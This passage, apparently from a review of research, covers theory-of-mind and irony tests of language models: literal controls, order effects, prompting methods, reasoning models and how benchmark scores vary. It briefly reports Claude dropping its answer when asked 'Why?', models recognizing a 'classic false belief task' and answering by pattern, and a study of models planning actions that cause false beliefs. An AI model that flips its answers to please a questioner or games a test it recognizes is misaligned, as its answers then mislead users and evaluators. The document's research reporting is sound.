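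*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of a white lie from the strange stories. Helen wants a rabbit, but her parents give her encyclopedias, and she tells them it's just what she wanted. If she rolled her eyes as she said it, the same sentence would be sarcastic, although the facts and her knowledge of them would be unchanged. Liu and colleagues built 100 longer conversations around white lies and tested nine models on them, including GPT-4o and o1, all of which did much worse than people. The models could keep track of who knew what, but often failed to use it to explain why someone had lied. Every model that de Haan and colleagues tested got full marks on the much shorter white-lie items in the strange stories.

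A correct answer about irony doesn't require reasoning about the speaker's mind. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models*, argue that "irony" names a relation between what a sentence means and what the speaker means by it. When a teenager rolls their eyes at a parent and says, "Nice T-shirt," the two meanings are opposites, but this relation doesn't specify how the parent works out what the teenager means. According to Katsos and Kissine, experiments suggest that people reason about the speaker's mental state only sometimes, depending on the situation, their age and whether they are autistic.

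### Why the test needs sincere remarks

Some irony tests for people contain only ironic remarks. *Examining Specific Theory-of-Mind Aspects in Amnestic and Non-Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment* describes a story from a clinical test in which Mary is too absorbed in a video game to thank her mother for making a dessert. Her mother says, "Your kindness really moves me." The test-taker gets one point for saying the remark isn't true and up to two more for explaining why the mother said it. "Not true" is also the right answer for the test's humour and sarcasm stories, so someone who always gave that answer would earn a third of the marks on all these stories.

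Literal controls are stories in which the same remarks are sincere. They prevent a responder from scoring well by calling every remark ironic. On a test with six ironic stories and six literal controls, a responder that calls all twelve remarks ironic scores 50%. Without the controls, it would score 100%.

Literal controls don't catch every shortcut, though. A responder could call a remark ironic whenever pleasant words follow an unpleasant event. It would be right about Nina whether the bicycle was broken or mended, without considering what she knew. Catching this shortcut requires a third version, in which the bicycle is broken but Nina hasn't looked at it yet. The table shows how four invented responders would do if asked whether Nina believed what she said.

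| Invented responder | Broken, and Nina knows | Mended, and Nina knows | Broken, but Nina hasn't looked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything ironic | right | wrong | wrong | 33% |
| Takes everything literally | wrong | right | right | 67% |
| Looks for a clash between words and facts | right | right | wrong | 67% |
| Considers what Nina knows | right | right | right | 100% |

The type of irony also matters. *Children's Processing of Written Ironic Praise and Ironic Criticism* compared sincere praise and criticism with ironic versions of both. Nina's remark is ironic criticism. An example of ironic praise is telling someone who has just cooked a superb meal that they are a hopeless cook. The children remembered the facts of the stories almost perfectly (98%) but understood ironic praise less well than the other three kinds of remark. A test that uses only remarks like Nina's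 therefore uses the easier kind of irony.

### Twelve stories, and a model that improved as it went

Strachan and colleagues used twelve stories, each with an ironic version and a literal control. They divided the versions between two lists so that nobody saw the same story twice in a session. About half of the fifty people got each list.

GPT-4 beat people on irony, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-70B fell short. The effect sizes don't show by how many stories, but the values the paper labels Z probably do: 0.00 for GPT-4, −0.17 for GPT-3.5 and −0.42 for Llama 2-70B. These match differences in the share of stories answered correctly. They can't be ordinary Z statistics, because GPT-3.5's effect size of 0.64 would correspond to a Z of about 5. On a test of twelve stories, they would mean that GPT-4 typically did no better than people, GPT-3.5 got two fewer stories right and Llama 2-70B got five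 fewer. GPT-4's lead is therefore very small. Most people probably made few or no mistakes, and GPT-4 made even fewer.

The two weaker models failed in different ways. GPT-3.5 got every literal control right, and its only errors were taking ironic remarks literally. Llama 2-70B made mistakes on both kinds of story. Assuming people typically got all twelve stories right, it got about seven, while guessing would get about six. The smaller Llama 2-13B scored about 8 percentage points higher than Llama 2-70B on irony, a difference small enough to be chance, although it scored 29 points lower on false belief.

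GPT-3.5 also did better on later stories than on earlier ones. All the stories appeared in one chat in a fixed order, so the later ones might just have been easier. Strachan and colleagues reran the test with the stories shuffled for each session, and GPT-3.5 still improved. It had also seemed to improve on the strange stories, but shuffling removed that effect.

The researchers described the improvement with a logistic regression, a statistical model of how the odds of a correct answer change. In the shuffled irony test, the estimated slope was 0.37 per story, so

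odds on story n = odds on story 1 × e^(0.37 × (n − 1))

Each new story raised the odds of a correct answer by about 45%. If GPT-3.5 had a hypothetical 50% chance of getting the first story right, it would have an 81% chance on the fifth and 98% on the twelfth. Its average score would therefore rise with the length of the test, from about 70% on six stories to 83% on twelve.

The researchers didn't tell GPT-3.5 whether its answers were right, but its input grew with each story. By the twelfth story, the input also included the eleven earlier stories, the same question after each one, and the model's answers. These earlier items therefore acted as part of the prompt, even though the researchers hadn't intended them as examples.

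GPT-3.5 might have learned from the earlier items that the question was about sincerity, or it might have settled into answering "no, she didn't believe it". The shuffled test can't distinguish these explanations, because it contained only ironic remarks and always answering no would have produced a perfect score. The original test also included sincere remarks, but its items were in a fixed order. GPT-3.5 got all the sincere remarks right, which suggests it wasn't just learning to say no. Together, the two tests make the first explanation more likely, but a shuffled test with both kinds of remark would be much better evidence.

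GPT-4 showed no order effect, but its score was already close to the maximum. Llama 2-70B had plenty of room to improve and didn't, so a longer prompt of this kind doesn't help every model. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) cite these findings in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* when they advise researchers to compare results from different task orders.

### Four possible meanings

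Multiple-choice questions can show how a model misinterprets an ironic remark. Jennifer Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, compared seven models with 374 people on white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphors, jokes, replies that break a rule of conversation, and judging whether two sentences belong together.

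In one of the irony stories, Stefan and Kim are fighting in the back of the car. Their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The possible answers are:

- He doesn't want to listen to his children arguing, which is correct.
- He enjoys hearing them fight, which is the literal reading.
- The air conditioning is keeping them cool, which fits the word "pleasant" and the car but not the situation.
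- He has remembered his wife's birthday, which has nothing to do with the story.

The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the numbers 1 to 4 as its answer and repeated each item with the options in five different orders.

The three smallest models did no better than chance on the tests as a whole. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002, beat chance on irony and came close to human performance on some tasks. But irony, jokes and replies that break a rule of conversation were the hardest tasks for the models overall. Hu and colleagues point out that the speaker violates an expectation in all three tasks, and suggest that the models may not represent some of people's social expectations.

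The better models made errors similar to people's. When people were wrong, they usually chose the literal reading and rarely one of the two irrelevant answers. Text-davinci-002 showed the same pattern but chose the literal reading more often than people did. A model that picks a literal reading, such as "he enjoys hearing them fight", has understood the sentence but missed the irony.

Hu and colleagues also removed the stories and left only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell more for irony than for any other task they tried this on, for both people and the three best models. This makes sense, because a remark like "it is so pleasant here" is probably sincere unless something in the situation suggests otherwise.

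The models needed the story, but not always its word order. When Hu and colleagues scrambled the words of each story, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the clear exception. A scrambled story still contains "fighting" alongside "pleasant", which may be enough to suggest irony, but it is much harder to work out from it who knew what. This result supports the idea that the models relied on a clash between words and facts. The researchers didn't give the scrambled stories to people, who might also manage with a few telling words.

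The remark was ironic in all 25 stories in their irony set, so a model could do well by always choosing the opposite of the literal meaning. *(RSA)^2 (2025)* added 25 more ironic stories and used a method that accounts for which figure of speech the speaker might be using. The method partly reduced the models' bias towards literal answers and towards answers that repeat words from the remark.

### The same stories in 2026, and a sitcom

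Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave the 25 stories to eight newer models. They also wrote questions about ironic remarks in two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. They shortened the context and changed the characters' names to make the scenes harder to recognize. Ten native speakers of each language answered the television questions.

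The table gives the percentage of irony questions answered correctly with a plain prompt, averaged over three wordings. The researchers turned off or minimized reasoning in models that normally reason before answering.

| | Written stories (English) | Television (English) | Television (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 85% | 78% |
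| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 50% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 48% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 35% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 40% | 30% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash did better than people in both languages, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched them in English. The other six models did worse in English on television dialogue than on the written stories, by 5 to 27 percentage points. A good score on short stories written for a test therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on conversation, at least for the weaker models. The human figures come from ten people per language, and Cao and colleagues use them only as a rough guide.

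On the written irony stories, more than 84% of the models' errors were literal readings. On the television questions, literal readings made up 54% of the models' errors in English and 76% in Chinese, compared with 45% and 15% of people's. People made only about 20 errors in Chinese, so their 15% represents three answers. The English shares are fairly close, but the models chose a literal reading far more often, in about a quarter of all their English answers compared with about 6% of people's.

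Cao and colleagues also tried two kinds of longer prompt, one asking the model to reason step by step and the other asking it to reason about the speaker's mental state and intentions. Across all the tasks in English, including irony, Llama-3.3-70B scored 66.8% with the plain prompt, 67.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 70.6% with reasoning about the speaker. Gemini-3.5-Flash's score fell from 93.5% with the plain prompt to 93.3% and 91.8% respectively. Small changes in wording also affected scores more with both longer prompts than with the plain one.

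Literal readings made up a smaller share of errors when models were prompted to reason about the speaker, and a larger share when they were prompted to reason step by step. But on the written stories, models that avoided the literal reading often chose a different wrong answer. A prompt about the speaker's intentions may simply suggest that the remark isn't meant literally. That hint is always useful when every remark in the irony test is ironic, but it could lower the score if the test included sincere remarks.

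### Flour all over the kitchen

One of the strange stories that de Haan and colleagues used comes close to the missing control, in which the remark doesn't fit the facts but the speaker may not know that. A father asks his son Kim to clean the kitchen. Kim also decides to clean inside the cabinets, and a pack of flour falls out and bursts everywhere. The father comes in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" The models had to say whether this was true and why he said it.

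The expected answer is that the father was being sarcastic. Claude and Grok-3-mini both mentioned sarcasm in their reasoning but concluded that he had seen only the clean part of the kitchen and hadn't noticed the flour yet. Grok-3-mini's reasoning also suggested that he might have glanced around too quickly or wanted to encourage Kim despite the accident.

Each model lost part of the credit for this story and scored 0.83 on sarcasm overall, or five points out of six, which is consistent with one half-right answer in three stories. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude with reasoning switched off all scored 1.00. One partial mistake is too little to show that reasoning made Claude worse at sarcasm.

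De Haan and colleagues suggest that the two models went wrong because they can't picture the kitchen and so don't infer that the father would almost certainly notice the flour. This is possible, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also had only the text, and they got full marks. A model can infer from the text alone that someone who walks into a room covered in flour will see it, though it may not always do so.

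The literal reading has some support. The story doesn't say that the father sees the flour, and someone who has just come through the door may speak before looking around properly. The father had also asked Kim to clean, so he would expect a clean kitchen. People made a similar choice about the glass chest when they said John would look for the cat where he had left it.

Sarcasm is still the better answer. The flour went everywhere, and the father is in the room talking about "everything". Readers also know that a story about a flour accident is unlikely to end with someone who hasn't noticed it, but that is knowledge about how people tell stories and has little to do with the father's mind. Claude and Grok-3-mini seem to have identified sarcasm as a possibility and then misjudged how likely it was. Partial credit seems fair, and it would be wrong to conclude that they don't understand sarcasm.

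De Haan and colleagues give no human scores for the flour story, but people don't always agree about sarcasm. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* reports that people called a message sarcastic in 82% of cases when the preceding events suggested sarcasm and in under 2% when they didn't. In a scenario about a student called Daniel who is struggling to prepare for an exam, 90% said the message was sarcastic when the events suggested it, 4% said maybe and 6% said no. If a similar minority of people thought Kim's father hadn't seen the flour, the two models would have given an unusual answer that some people also give.

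Two more versions of the story would show whether a model's answers depend on what the father knows. In one, he calls out from the hallway before he reaches the kitchen, so he is probably sincere. In the other, he brushes flour off his sleeve as he speaks, so he must have noticed it. The question could also ask whether he is more likely to be sarcastic or sincere, just as Strachan and colleagues reworded their faux pas question to ask which answer was more likely. A model would then not lose points just for mentioning that he might not have seen the mess.

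## Instructions to reason and models trained to reason

A prompt can also tell a model how to reach an answer. When early language models did badly on false-belief stories, researchers had usually asked them for a single word or a choice between options. In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) suspected that the models would do better if they wrote out their reasoning first.

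### Sixteen stories and four prompts

Moghaddam and Honey adapted sixteen short stories from a set that brain researchers use to locate the areas involved in theory of mind. The stories are about what people think or will find out. In one, Sarah puts her high heels under her dress on the morning of a school dance and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and later puts them under Sarah's bed. The question is whether Sarah, when she gets ready, assumes the shoes are under her dress. The right answer is yes for eight stories and no for the other eight.

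Another sixteen stories, about photographs, maps and other records, served as controls. In one, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down before the film is ready. The question is whether the photograph shows the apple on the tree. Like Sarah's belief, the photograph is out of date, but answering doesn't require reasoning about what anyone thinks.

The models received the belief stories with four kinds of prompt:

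- Plain. The prompt contains only the story and the question.
- Step by step. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step".
- Worked examples. Two solved stories come first. In one, Anne makes lasagna in a blue dish and leaves, and Ian eats it and refills the dish with spaghetti. The solution explains that Anne wasn't there, so she doesn't know about the spaghetti and doesn't think the dish contains it.
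- Both. The prompt combines the worked examples with the step-by-step instruction.

Each model answered every story twenty times with each prompt, and the researchers marked the answers by hand. The table gives approximate scores for the plain and combined prompts.

| Model | Plain | Both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | 68% | no improvement |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 63% | 83% |
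| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 91% |

The step-by-step instruction alone added 10 percentage points for GPT-4 and 6 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The worked examples alone added 25 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

The human baseline of 87% came from 125 people recruited online. They had 18 seconds to read each story and then saw the question on a new screen, whereas the models still had the story in their input when they answered. Moghaddam and Honey say that these differences rule out a direct comparison, so GPT-4's 100% doesn't mean it reasons about beliefs better than people do.

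GPT-3.5-turbo scored low with the plain prompt mainly because it answered that the story gave too little information. Strachan and colleagues found that the GPT models did the same on the faux pas test. Each worked example ends with a definite answer, so the examples also showed the model that it should commit to one. This may explain some of its 41-point gain.

This can't explain the gain for GPT-3-davinci-003, which nearly always gave a definite answer. With the plain prompt, it failed the same six stories in all twenty runs, including one that is almost the same as the Maxi story. It averaged 63%, so it got the other ten right nearly every time. GPT-4's whole improvement came from four stories. The twenty runs therefore added little information, and the sample is effectively sixteen stories.

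The models might have copied the reasoning in the examples, which in both cases is that someone was absent and so doesn't know what happened. Moghaddam and Honey tested this on the stories that GPT-4 and GPT-3-davinci-003 had failed. Scores still rose when they replaced the examples with solved stories about maps and satellite photographs, or about everyday consequences, such as whether a woman will have lunch after her roommate takes it by mistake. The examples seem to have encouraged careful inference in general, although the test covered only four stories for one model and six for the other. Sahin and colleagues later found a similar overlap in a newer model, where the same internal signal tracked outdated beliefs and outdated photographs.

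### Keeping only what the character knows

A more specialized prompt has the model work out what a character knows, then answer the question in a separate step. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) took this idea from simulation theory, the view that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position.

In their example, a woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man replaces it with oat milk. She adds cinnamon, and a customer receives the drink. The question is what kind of latte the woman believes the customer got. Models that reasoned step by step about the full story often answered oat milk, which is what the customer really got. The method of Wilf and colleagues uses two prompts:

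1. The first contains the story and asks which events the woman knows about. The model should list the whole milk, the cinnamon and the serving of the drink, and leave out the swap.
2. The second contains only this shortened story and asks the original question.

Wilf and colleagues tested the method on ToMi, the collection that Sap and colleagues used, and on BigTOM, a set of more natural stories written with the help of GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of false-belief questions that each model answered correctly. Guessing would score 50%, but a model could score lower by declining to answer, as the Llama 2 models often did.

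| | BigTOM, plain | BigTOM, step by step | BigTOM, two prompts | ToMi, plain | ToMi, step by step | ToMi, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89 | 93 | 92 | 26 | 74 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41 | 56 | 71 | 67 | 34 | 81 |
| Llama 2-13B | 41 | 52 | 62 | 39 | 17 | 36 |
| Llama 2-7B | 48 | 32 | 71 | 28 | 24 | 40 |

The two-prompt method beat the plain prompt in seven of the eight comparisons. The effect of step-by-step reasoning was much less predictable. On the same ToMi questions, it halved GPT-3.5-turbo's score and nearly tripled GPT-4's.

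Further tests on GPT-3.5-turbo showed that both the separate prompts and the shortening of the story mattered. When one prompt asked for both steps, the model scored 59% on ToMi, lower than with the plain prompt. When Wilf and colleagues kept two prompts but used the first to ask for general step-by-step reasoning, it scored 32%. Adding three examples of how to shorten a story raised the two-prompt score from 81% to 86%. When paid annotators shortened the stories instead, the model scored 96% on both collections.

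Wilf and colleagues conclude that models could nearly solve these tests if they were as good as people at identifying what a character knows. That is probably true, but the shortened story is no longer a false-belief task. It mentions only one kind of milk, so the woman's belief matches the text, and a model can answer without distinguishing her belief from the facts. In the annotators' version, people had done all the reasoning about what she knew. The 81% the model scored without the annotators' help is better evidence about the model, because it had to do that reasoning itself in the first step.

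The method also depends on the story containing facts that the character doesn't know. Wilf and colleagues tried it on thirty questions about real texts, where the reader has to infer what isn't stated. For a blog post about someone who hadn't replied to a message, GPT-3.5-turbo correctly suggested that the person was busy with schoolwork, but in other cases it made things up.

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, tried a simpler approach that keeps the whole story. They began the model's response with a sentence such as "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", naming the character in the question, and let the model continue. They tested this on two multiple-choice collections in which nobody moves an object, *ToMBench* and a set of conversations called ToMATO.

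On ToMATO questions about one character's state of mind, this opening raised Llama-3-8B's score from 54.9% to 67.5% and Llama-3-70B's from 81.4% to 83.1%. But Llama-3-8B also reached 64.0% when its response began with "Let's think step by step", so most of its gain came from reasoning of any kind before answering. In all three models that Shinoda and colleagues tested this way, the sentence about the character did better than the general one by a small margin of 2.5 to 3.5 points.

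### Instructions that lowered the score

The same instruction can raise a model's score or lower it sharply, depending on where it is placed. Llama-3-8B scored 25.6% on the ToMATO questions, about what guessing would give, when "Let's think step by step" was at the end of the prompt rather than the start of the response. With the instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o mini fell from 77.7% to 50.5%, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 60.5% to 73.7%.

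Small changes to the sentence about shoes mattered just as much. Llama-3-8B scored 62.8% on ToMATO when the sentence named the character, 29.4% when it said "others' shoes", and 16.2% when it said "shoes of others". Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the name is probably necessary to guide the reasoning. But 16.2% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many responses contained no usable answer, so some of the drop may not reflect a worse understanding of the characters.

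*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern across the field, in which worked examples generally helped on theory-of-mind tests but step-by-step instructions without examples often didn't. In one study it covers, such instructions didn't improve results for any of ten models, including GPT-4, and could make them worse.

An instruction to think about someone else may raise a model's score for reasons other than better reasoning about that person. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played a repeated game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Asking the models to predict the employer's choice before making their own raised the payoffs of all three models tested with and without the instruction. GPT-4.1's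 payoff rose from 18.5 points per round to 27.8, which was not significantly different from people's. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted them worse than chance, and its payoff still rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

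### Reasoning models on the standard tests

Developers have since built reasoning into the models themselves by training them with reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

In a January 2026 study, De Haan and colleagues tested four models trained to reason: GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Claude was the only one whose reasoning they could switch off entirely, so they also tested it that way. They used tests from a 2023 study by van Duijn and others, in which most models had done worse than children aged seven to ten. An answer earned two points if it and its explanation were both right, one point if it came close, and none otherwise. The scores below are shares of the maximum.

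All the models got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories, where the question is what one character believes. On the second-order stories, where the question is what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini lost points, because it mixed up what the two characters knew.

The strange stories were almost as easy. Every model got full marks on lies, pretence, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. Models lost marks only on sarcasm, in the story about the flour, and on a double bluff. In the double-bluff story, a clever hide-and-seek player chooses between a tree and a shed, and picks the shed, which hides people better but is the obvious choice. The expected explanation is that the seeker won't look somewhere so obvious. DeepSeek R1 and both versions of Claude considered this but answered that the player simply wanted the better hiding place. De Haan and colleagues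 acknowledge that this explanation also makes sense.

Another test asked about longer chains of belief, such as whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him, and about plain facts in the same stories. Claude answered all the questions correctly with reasoning on and 92% with it off. The length of the chain doesn't seem to have caused the errors on questions about beliefs and intentions. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% at the third level of nesting but 100% at the fourth and fifth, and the errors fell on the same few questions.

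### Fourteen questions about altered stories

Ullman's altered stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories with the same alterations. In one, Jake finds a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" that is full of toys. In another, Adu's flower is moved while he is at school. Their results cover seven of the eight alterations, with two questions for each.

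The table gives each model's average over the fourteen questions, its average without the transparent-container and "on" stories, and the number of questions on which it got full marks.

| Model | All 14 questions | Without those two stories | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 71% | 100% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 85% | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64% | 90% | 8 |
| Grok-3-mini | 64% | 90% | 8 |
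| Claude, reasoning off | 50% | 70% | 4 |

De Haan and colleagues call the transparent-container story 2A and the "on" story 2B, following Ullman's numbering. In 2A, Adu puts the flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In 2B, Adu leaves it on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. In both, Adu returns to the room and should be able to see the flower. GPT-5 got half marks on 2A. Every other score on these two stories was zero, because the models said Adu would look in the flower's original place.

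De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they can't picture the room. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since people can picture a room and they also chose the old place when Strachan and colleagues gave them stories with these two alterations. The new stories are a little clearer than the earlier ones because Adu is already in the room when the question is asked. However, they keep Ullman's statement that the character doesn't know what happened, which may also have misled people. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on any of their items, so nobody knows whether a score of zero on them is worse than a typical human score.

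The phone-call story is more informative, because people generally got Ullman's version right and GPT-4 failed it in 2023. In the story, Lin calls Adu to say he is going to move the flower to the suitcase, and Adu believes him. All four reasoning models got full marks on both questions. Claude with reasoning off got full marks on one and half marks on the other. The strongest evidence against the 2023 models therefore doesn't apply to these newer ones.

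A few of the remaining errors may be due more to the questions than to the models. In one story, Jake is driving to Leiden and comes to a road sign, but he can't read. The model has to say which way he will turn, which the story doesn't determine, and GPT-5 scored zero. Another item contains the statement that Jake is a shoe enthusiast and is delighted to find the box, followed by "True/False?". DeepSeek R1 worked out that Jake knew the box held toys and had no reason to be delighted, but it wavered and then answered "true" because it took the statement as part of the story.

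The scoring may understate the gap between Claude with reasoning on and Claude with reasoning off. Models whose reasoning wasn't visible had to answer a follow-up question, "Why?", and could earn half marks by changing their answers. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and then writes a "nike shoes" label on it. With reasoning off, Claude said that Jake would believe the label because it would override his memory. Asked why, it replied "You're right to question this!" and switched to the right answer. Claude got no half marks with reasoning on, so counting only full marks would leave that score at 71% but lower the score with reasoning off from 50% to 29%.

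### More reliable answers or a new ability

De Haan and colleagues conclude that training to reason made the models more robust and did not give them a new ability. On this view, the older models could already solve such stories, but an unusual detail or wording easily led them to a wrong answer. They draw on research by Yang Yue and others, which found that reasoning training mostly makes a model more likely to reach solutions it could already reach in some attempts before that training.

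The difference is easier to see with numbers. If a model solves a story with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of getting a story right on a single attempt from 20% to 90%. Before training, the model had a 99% chance of getting the story right at least once in twenty attempts, so training has made success more common, but the model could already solve the story.

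De Haan and colleagues propose comparing models this way in future work. The comparison would need questions that a model can't get right by luck, because a model that guesses between two options will almost always be right at least once in twenty attempts.

Their evidence fits this view but doesn't establish it. Claude did about equally well on the strange stories with reasoning on and off, and the gap appeared on the altered stories, which contain details that can mislead. Its corrections after "Why?" might also show that it could already solve the problem. But "Why?" can sound like a challenge, and a model that changes its answer when challenged will often reach the right one if only two are plausible. Models also got half marks for abandoning a correct answer, so half marks alone don't show whether the answer improved or got worse. Claude has had the same training even when reasoning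 is switched off, so comparing the two settings doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

The chains of thought show the models using a method like the one Wilf and colleagues had to build into their prompts. When asked what Ama thought Matthias believed, Claude, without being told to, first listed what the story said about each person's beliefs and noticed that some of this was only Hannah's opinion about Ama.

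### "A classic false belief task"

Reasoning models sometimes name the test they are taking. In the story about the flower on the chest, Claude listed the events in order, called it "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. A model that recognizes the test could give the usual answer, that the absent character is wrong, without working out what the character in this particular story can see.

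De Haan and colleagues doubt that recognition explains the high scores, because recognition wouldn't help with other kinds of test, such as the strange stories. Claude's results on the altered stories support their view. With reasoning on, Claude got full marks on the see-through shoe box, the warning from a friend and the phone call, although the usual solution gives the wrong answer in all three. People also make the mistake Claude made about the chest.

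De Haan and colleagues also report results that are harder to reconcile with this, from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and others that used a reworded version of ToMi. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the character was mistaken and when the character was right. OpenAI's o3-mini is a small reasoning model with three settings for how much it reasons.

| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Average |
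|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |

As o3-mini reasoned more, it became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, so its average didn't change. This looks like a response bias toward treating every character as mistaken. A study that reported only false-belief scores would have found a large improvement. The full o1 model, by contrast, did somewhat better on true beliefs with more reasoning, rising from 37% to 49%, though that is still far below GPT-4o's 80.5%.

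The same study provides better evidence for robustness on *FANToM*, where one measure requires a model to answer every question about a conversation correctly. On this measure, o1-preview scored 44.4% and DeepSeek R1 37.9%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-4o. But the smaller o3-mini never scored above 1.9%, so training to reason was not enough by itself to produce a high score.

### When more reasoning didn't help

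Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four others and found no consistent advantage for the reasoning models. In every pairing, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench and worse on the ToMATO conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which asks about chains of up to four beliefs in stories where characters may lie. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on HiToM and GPT-4o scored 61%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 55% and its non-reasoning V3 scored 69%.

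More reasoning could also lower the score. On HiToM, o3's score fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers were mostly very long, and their most common length was about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning hurts performance on complex questions about other minds.

A limit on response length may account for part of this. Where they could, Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English), so many of DeepSeek R1's long wrong answers may have been cut off before it finished. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer. Its score rose from 48% to 71%. It had scored 56% without any reasoning, so a moderate amount helped.

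Gong and colleagues also found that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better on HiToM when the questions had no answer options. The chains of thought suggest that the models had been looking for the best-fitting option instead of working out the answer from the story. Multiple-choice questions prevent vague answers, but they can evidently encourage this shortcut.

### The newest scores

The newest model De Haan and colleagues tested on altered stories was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Studies published later in 2026 used other tasks, and several still found large differences between models.

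*OmniToM* (2026) had models spell out what the characters in a story believe. GPT-5 scored 89 out of 100 on false-belief stories, 91 on hints, 88 on strange stories and 73 on faux pas. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored higher on all four, with 96 on false beliefs and 79 on faux pas. Both models scored lowest on faux pas, as GPT-4 had in the tests by Strachan and colleagues.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would lead others to hold certain beliefs. The reported differences between models imply success rates on the false-belief tasks of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. Causing a false belief is evidently much harder than answering a question about one, for both people and models.

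Scores also still depend on how the questions are presented. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models, most of them small, on fourteen belief questions. The models averaged 77% on false-belief stories, compared with 98% for people. Between 16 and 34 of the models got all fourteen questions right, depending on how the researchers presented them.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (October 2026) includes OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol and uses questions about chains of belief that a reader can't answer by tracking a shorter chain. Told to answer directly, GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% right on questions about one character's belief and 32.5% on chains of four. The three other leading models averaged about 67% on the simplest questions, and each scored between 14.5% and 17.0% on chains of four. In a small pilot, people scored 6.7% on chains of four, but they couldn't reread the stories while answering. They scored 41.7%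 on matching questions that a shorter chain could answer, which suggests that people rely on such shortcuts too.

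## How fine-tuning changes the scores

Fine-tuning is further training for a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Developers use it to train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and, in the case of reasoning models, work through problems. Some researchers have also fine-tuned models directly on theory-of-mind stories. Any of this training can raise or lower a score, and a higher score doesn't always mean that the model has become better at working out what people think.

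### Models and schoolchildren

In 2023 van Duijn and others compared four base models, which were trained only to predict text, with seven instruction-tuned models. The base models included the original GPT-3, and the tuned ones ranged from the small Falcon-7B-instruct to GPT-4. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) reprints the study.

Thirty-seven children aged seven and eight took the Sally-Anne tests and the strange stories. Another 36, aged nine and ten, took a test with longer chains of mental states. In one of its stories, Helen sends her new classmate Sam to the wrong place for stamps, and Sam wonders whether she was playing a prank or was confused herself. The children then judged statements such as "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew the location of the store".

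Averaged over all the tests, no base model reached the children's level. The only models that came close to it or passed it were large, instruction-tuned ones, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the rest. The size of the gap depended on the test:

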